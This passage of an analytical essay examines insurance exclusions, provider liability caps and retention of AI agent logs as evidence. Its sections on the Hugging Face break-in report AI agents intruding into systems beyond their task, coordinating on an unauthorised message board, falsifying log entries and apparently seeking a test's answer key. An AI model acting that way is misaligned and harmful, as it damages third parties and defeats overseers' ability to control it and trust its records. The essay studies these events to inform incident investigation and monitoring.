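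State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026, but Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption, though she thinks broad exclusions could make policies harder to sell. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may fall under what insurers call silent cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI.

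### Why an exclusion can help or hurt monitoring

A deployer without insurance has more of its own money at risk, which should make it more careful, but it has no insurer to inspect its agents or reward good practice. Suppose a deployer faces a 4% chance each year of a $1 million claim, and could halve that chance by paying someone $10,000 to review its agent's logs. If insured, it pays the first $25,000 of any claim.

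| Deployer's position | Expected yearly saving from the review | Worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Insured, with the same premium either way | $500 | No |
| Uninsured, and able to pay $1 million | $20,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $200,000 in assets | $4,000 | No |
| Insured, with $15,000 off the premium for the review | $15,500 | Yes |

The exclusion leads the wealthy deployer, but not the poorer one, to review its logs. A discount would lead both to do so, and the insurer could afford it because the review cuts its expected claims by $19,500. But the insurer must be able to check that the review happens.

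The Institute for Law & AI lists the tools that insurers use to discipline their clients, including safety standards, risk-adjusted premiums, audits and direct monitoring. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to use them on a client's agents. But few insurers seem to have been using them anyway. A mid-2025 survey of 144 Lloyd's of London market participants, which CSIS quotes, found that insurers collected little data on AI use when they wrote policies. Most deployers therefore lose only the prospect of insurer oversight when a policy excludes AI.

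Exclusions could also discourage firms from recording AI use. If a policy covers a clerk's mistakes but not an agent's, a firm whose log proves that an agent made a mistaken payment could lose its cover. Berkley's wording weakens this incentive, because an allegation of AI use is enough to trigger the exclusion whatever the log contains. The incentive is stronger under policies whose cover depends on who acted. A post-mortem of the Hugging Face break-in, written with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised them to check how their cyber policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions. Nobody has documented a firm hiding an agent's role for this reason, and a firm that lied to its insurer about that role would risk losing the whole policy.

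### What agent insurers ask for

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures agents for up to $50 million, and Armilla covers failures such as false outputs for up to $25 million. Both limits are small for a large company. AXA XL's generative AI cover, launched in 2024, excludes companies that only use third-party services such as ChatGPT, because insurers find it much harder to check a model their client didn't build.

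AIUC publishes the most detailed requirements. Its standard, AIUC-1, includes a control on logging, which myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* reproduces:

| Feature of the log | Status under the control |
|---|---|
| Inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Core |
| Access controls and removal of sensitive data | Core |
| Retention period | Core, but only "appropriate" |
| Protection against undetected changes | Supplemental |

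Typical evidence is a screenshot of the logging code, the settings or some sample entries. A screenshot can prove that logging was on when it was taken, but not that the log was complete or that anyone read it. The control doesn't prohibit deleting the log after 30 days. It also makes protection against tampering optional, although an opponent in court would probably attack any weakness there first.

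AIUC puts more effort into testing how agents behave. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, which made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy. AIUC-1 also requires new performance tests every quarter. Testing could prevent harm directly, since a company can fix the problems it finds before they affect customers.

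It is unclear whether better logging earns a lower premium. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would reflect how safe a system is. Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for stronger safeguards, but their examples come from other kinds of insurance. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections. No comparable figure seems to exist for agent logs. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, so they have a stake in the claim that insurance makes agents safer.

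Evidence on whether cyber insurance improves security is mixed. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that cyber insurers mostly failed to improve security because they competed on price and rarely enforced their requirements. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years at insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. But firms that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, so the survey isn't proof that insurers caused the difference.

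Insurers also want logs to help them decide whether to pay a claim. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. To apply that exclusion to the forged invoice, an insurer would have to find out whether the model missed the mismatched account numbers or the deployer never told it to compare them. The insurer could test the bare model on the same inputs, but only if someone had kept those inputs and recorded the model version.

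In most American states, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. A missing log could therefore help the policyholder, unless the policy makes logging a condition of cover. This gives insurers a reason to add that condition. If they did, a deployer that failed to keep logs could lose its insurance even if no court found that it had destroyed evidence.

Under Munich Re's aiSure, the insurer and the customer agree on a performance target for an AI system, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. The customer needs a record of errors to collect the money, so it has a reason to keep one even though a plaintiff might want the same record.

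Insurers may eventually monitor agents directly. Trout and colleagues propose that model providers send insurers data much like truck telematics, including which tools an agent uses, how often it takes high-impact actions, and whether human approvals happen as designed. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, proposing that agents' traces be used to estimate the risk of each task for each customer. The actuary James Li explains that this appeals to insurers because thin audit trails and unpredictable behaviour make agents' risks hard to price. Live data could also support monitoring, but only if the insurer or the deployer acted on it in time.

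### What contracts give a customer after an incident

A deployer that buys an agent from a developer usually accepts the developer's terms. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, cap OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. CSIS says Anthropic and other providers have comparable terms.

If the bookkeeping firm paid $100 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $1,200 under such a cap. The forged invoice was for $8,240, so the firm or its client would bear at least $7,040 of the loss, even if the model alone caused it. The firm might recover nothing, because these contracts typically contain no promises about performance, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re.

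The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to pay business customers' costs if someone claims that the AI infringed a copyright or similar right. CSIS lists many harms outside that promise, including bodily injury, employment discrimination and AI-driven fraud. The employer whose agent wrongly rejected 300 applicants would face their claims without the developer's help, although its employment practices insurance might cover them.

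The liability caps are defensible because developers can't predict what thousands of customers will do with their models, and they can't buy enough insurance for their own risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while the lawsuits against AI companies run into billions. But a developer that can lose only $1,200 to a customer has little reason to keep detailed records of that customer's sessions as evidence for the customer's disputes.

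The deployer therefore needs to secure its own evidence, because the default records of a product like Claude Code may be incomplete or gone within a month. A better contract would require the developer to stop deleting records when the customer reports an incident, hand over the full session by a deadline, and identify the model version. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists audit rights and notice of changes among the provider arrangements a bank could document for a high-risk agent. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a five-person bookkeeping firm will probably have to accept the standard ones. CSIS reports that even large deployers accept liability terms from AI companies that they would refuse from other suppliers.

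An agent may also agree to terms that nobody at the deployer has read. The law firm Venable warns in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that a company may be bound when its agent enters a website that requires visitors to accept its terms. Those terms could limit what the website owes the company or what records the website must provide. The agent's log might be the company's only evidence of what the agent agreed to.

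People outside the contract have no contractual right to the logs. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. An outsider can still sue, and a liability cap in a contract it didn't sign generally doesn't limit what it can recover, so a developer has more reason to fear outsiders' claims than those of its own customers.

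### Zero retention and short retention

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a model provider promises not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to any exceptions in the contract. This protects privacy and leaves less data for hackers to steal or courts to demand. The court order that required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs did not cover customers with these agreements.

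The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* recommends zero retention for a company's highest-risk work, on the grounds that nobody can subpoena data that doesn't exist. The post overstates the protection, because a zero-retention agreement covers only the provider's copy, and the deployer's own software still receives the output and may store it. More importantly, an injured person most needs a record when the work is high-risk.

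The post is unusually open about the motive, and advises engineers to imagine a hostile lawyer reading the agent's reasoning to a jury. It puts the price of storage at three cents a gigabyte, or $30 for 1,000 gigabytes, so storage costs alone are a poor reason to delete logs, though searching and reviewing them costs much more. This one blog post is evidence that engineers are hearing this advice, but it doesn't show how many companies follow it.

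### Keeping actions and deleting reasoning

The post proposes dividing each log in two. The action record contains what the agent did, on whose instructions, with which model and tools, and what changed as a result. The written reasoning contains the agent's speculation and the plans it rejected. Engineers would store the two separately and delete them on different schedules:

| Record | Suggested retention |
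|---|---|
| Tool calls and audit entries | 12 months or more |
| Prompts and final responses | 90 days to a year |
| Records in regulated work, such as finance and health care | 3 to 7 years |
| Written reasoning and rejected plans | As short as practical, usually weeks |

If something went wrong, an engineer would move the relevant reasoning into a permanent case file before its retention period ended. tianpan.co calls these periods defensible but cites no ruling that approves them. The twelve-month minimum is shorter than the two years an injured person in Texas generally has to sue, so a company that kept only the minimum could lose the record it was counting on for its defence.

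The argument for deleting an agent's reasoning is that it might sound bad in court. In the post's example, an agent writes that a customer is probably exploiting the refund policy, considers denying the claim, decides this may be unfair and passes the case to a person. The post's concern is that a lawyer would read out only the first half. That danger is real but exaggerated, because federal evidence rules generally let the company insist that the jury hear the rest.

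AIUC recommends something similar, for better reasons. It would have banks rely on inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, permissions and approvals, and treat the agent's own explanation as unverified. It warns that unreliable written reasoning can give false assurance, and lists risks to privacy, security, legal privilege and trade secrets.

Unverified evidence can still be useful. Investigators interview people even though human witnesses also give false reasons for what they did. Trout and colleagues, despite their connection to AIUC, say an ideal reconstruction of an incident would include the agent's full chain of thought.

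The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the proposal, because investigators had both kinds of record:

| Question | With the action record only | With the reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents used the unauthorised message board? | They could count them | Little added |
| What did the agents do to Hugging Face? | Commands and results, apart from falsified entries | A possible check on those entries |
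| Why did they do it? | What they told each other, and guesses from the files they opened | The reasons each agent wrote down |
| Did they recognise that the attack was outside their task? | Only if they mentioned it to another agent | Some wrote that they did |

Without a record of the agents' reasoning, evidence of their motive could be lost. CSIS describes the agents as looking for the answer key to their test. METR's investigators, who had read the reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A list of the files they opened might fit either explanation. The difference matters because a developer could address the first by hiding the answers better, while the second suggests a problem with how it trains and rewards its models.

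In this case the agents also sent one another tens of thousands of messages, which would count as actions and be kept under the proposal. An agent working alone would leave no messages like these, so deleting its reasoning would remove more of the evidence about why it acted.

Short retention does the least damage when someone notices the harm quickly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. If OpenAI had been deleting reasoning after two weeks and had stopped deleting it that day, it would still have had all the reasoning since 2 July, including from the attack. It would have lost the reasoning from any earlier escapes, and California alleges that OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack.

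The post also suggests storing full reasoning only for errors and a small random sample of successful requests. This would be a mistake for agents that handle money. The bank accepted the forged payment, so the software would have classed it as a success. If the sample was one in 100, there would be a 99% chance that the reasoning was not kept. A deployer could avoid this by keeping the reasoning behind every payment and other hard-to-reverse action until the deadline for suing had passed. Deleting the rest early would still protect most of what users type.

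### Side effects of keeping more

The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations is evidence of the harm to chatbot users' privacy. It is safe to infer that agents' users face the same kind of harm. According to iTeh Standards, under the draft international standard on AI logging, companies should balance the detail of their logs against privacy and performance.

A large log store is also a likely target for thieves, though this is an inference from other data breaches. Agents handle account numbers, customer files and sometimes passwords, and a full log gathers them in one place. At least one product, Claude Code, has a documented weakness because it keeps its local transcripts in plain text. Removing sensitive details before storing the logs reduces the danger, but it can remove evidence. If the software had masked both account numbers in the bookkeeping firm's log, nobody could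 have seen that they differed.

At the false alarm rate that *Auditable Agents* reports from testing, a company with 50 agents, each making 1,000 harmless calls a day, would get 600 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 20 hours, the work of two or three full-time employees. If the company hires nobody, its existing reviewers will probably start dismissing alerts without reading them, and the company will have a record of warnings it ignored.

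Staff may also stop writing down safety concerns, though the evidence for this comes from other fields. Trout and colleagues report signs that companies with cyber insurance suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and they see no reason to think AI will be different. Venable describes a record that could have this effect, a log proving that someone skipped a patent review after a system had flagged a problem. An engineer warned about such records might raise the next concern by phone. This would be hard to detect because the concern would leave no written record.

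Finally, the costs favour large companies. If an audit cost $20,000, to take a hypothetical figure, a company with 100 agents would pay $200 for each, while a company with one agent would pay the full amount. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that thorough checks of AI systems currently take so much manual work that many customers will find them prohibitive. Their proposal to have model providers send data straight to insurers would make cover cheaper for small firms, but those firms would then depend on the providers for evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have more than 80% of the business market for access to these models. If an insurer refused a claim on the grounds that the model was at fault, the company that built the model would hold much of the evidence for or against that.
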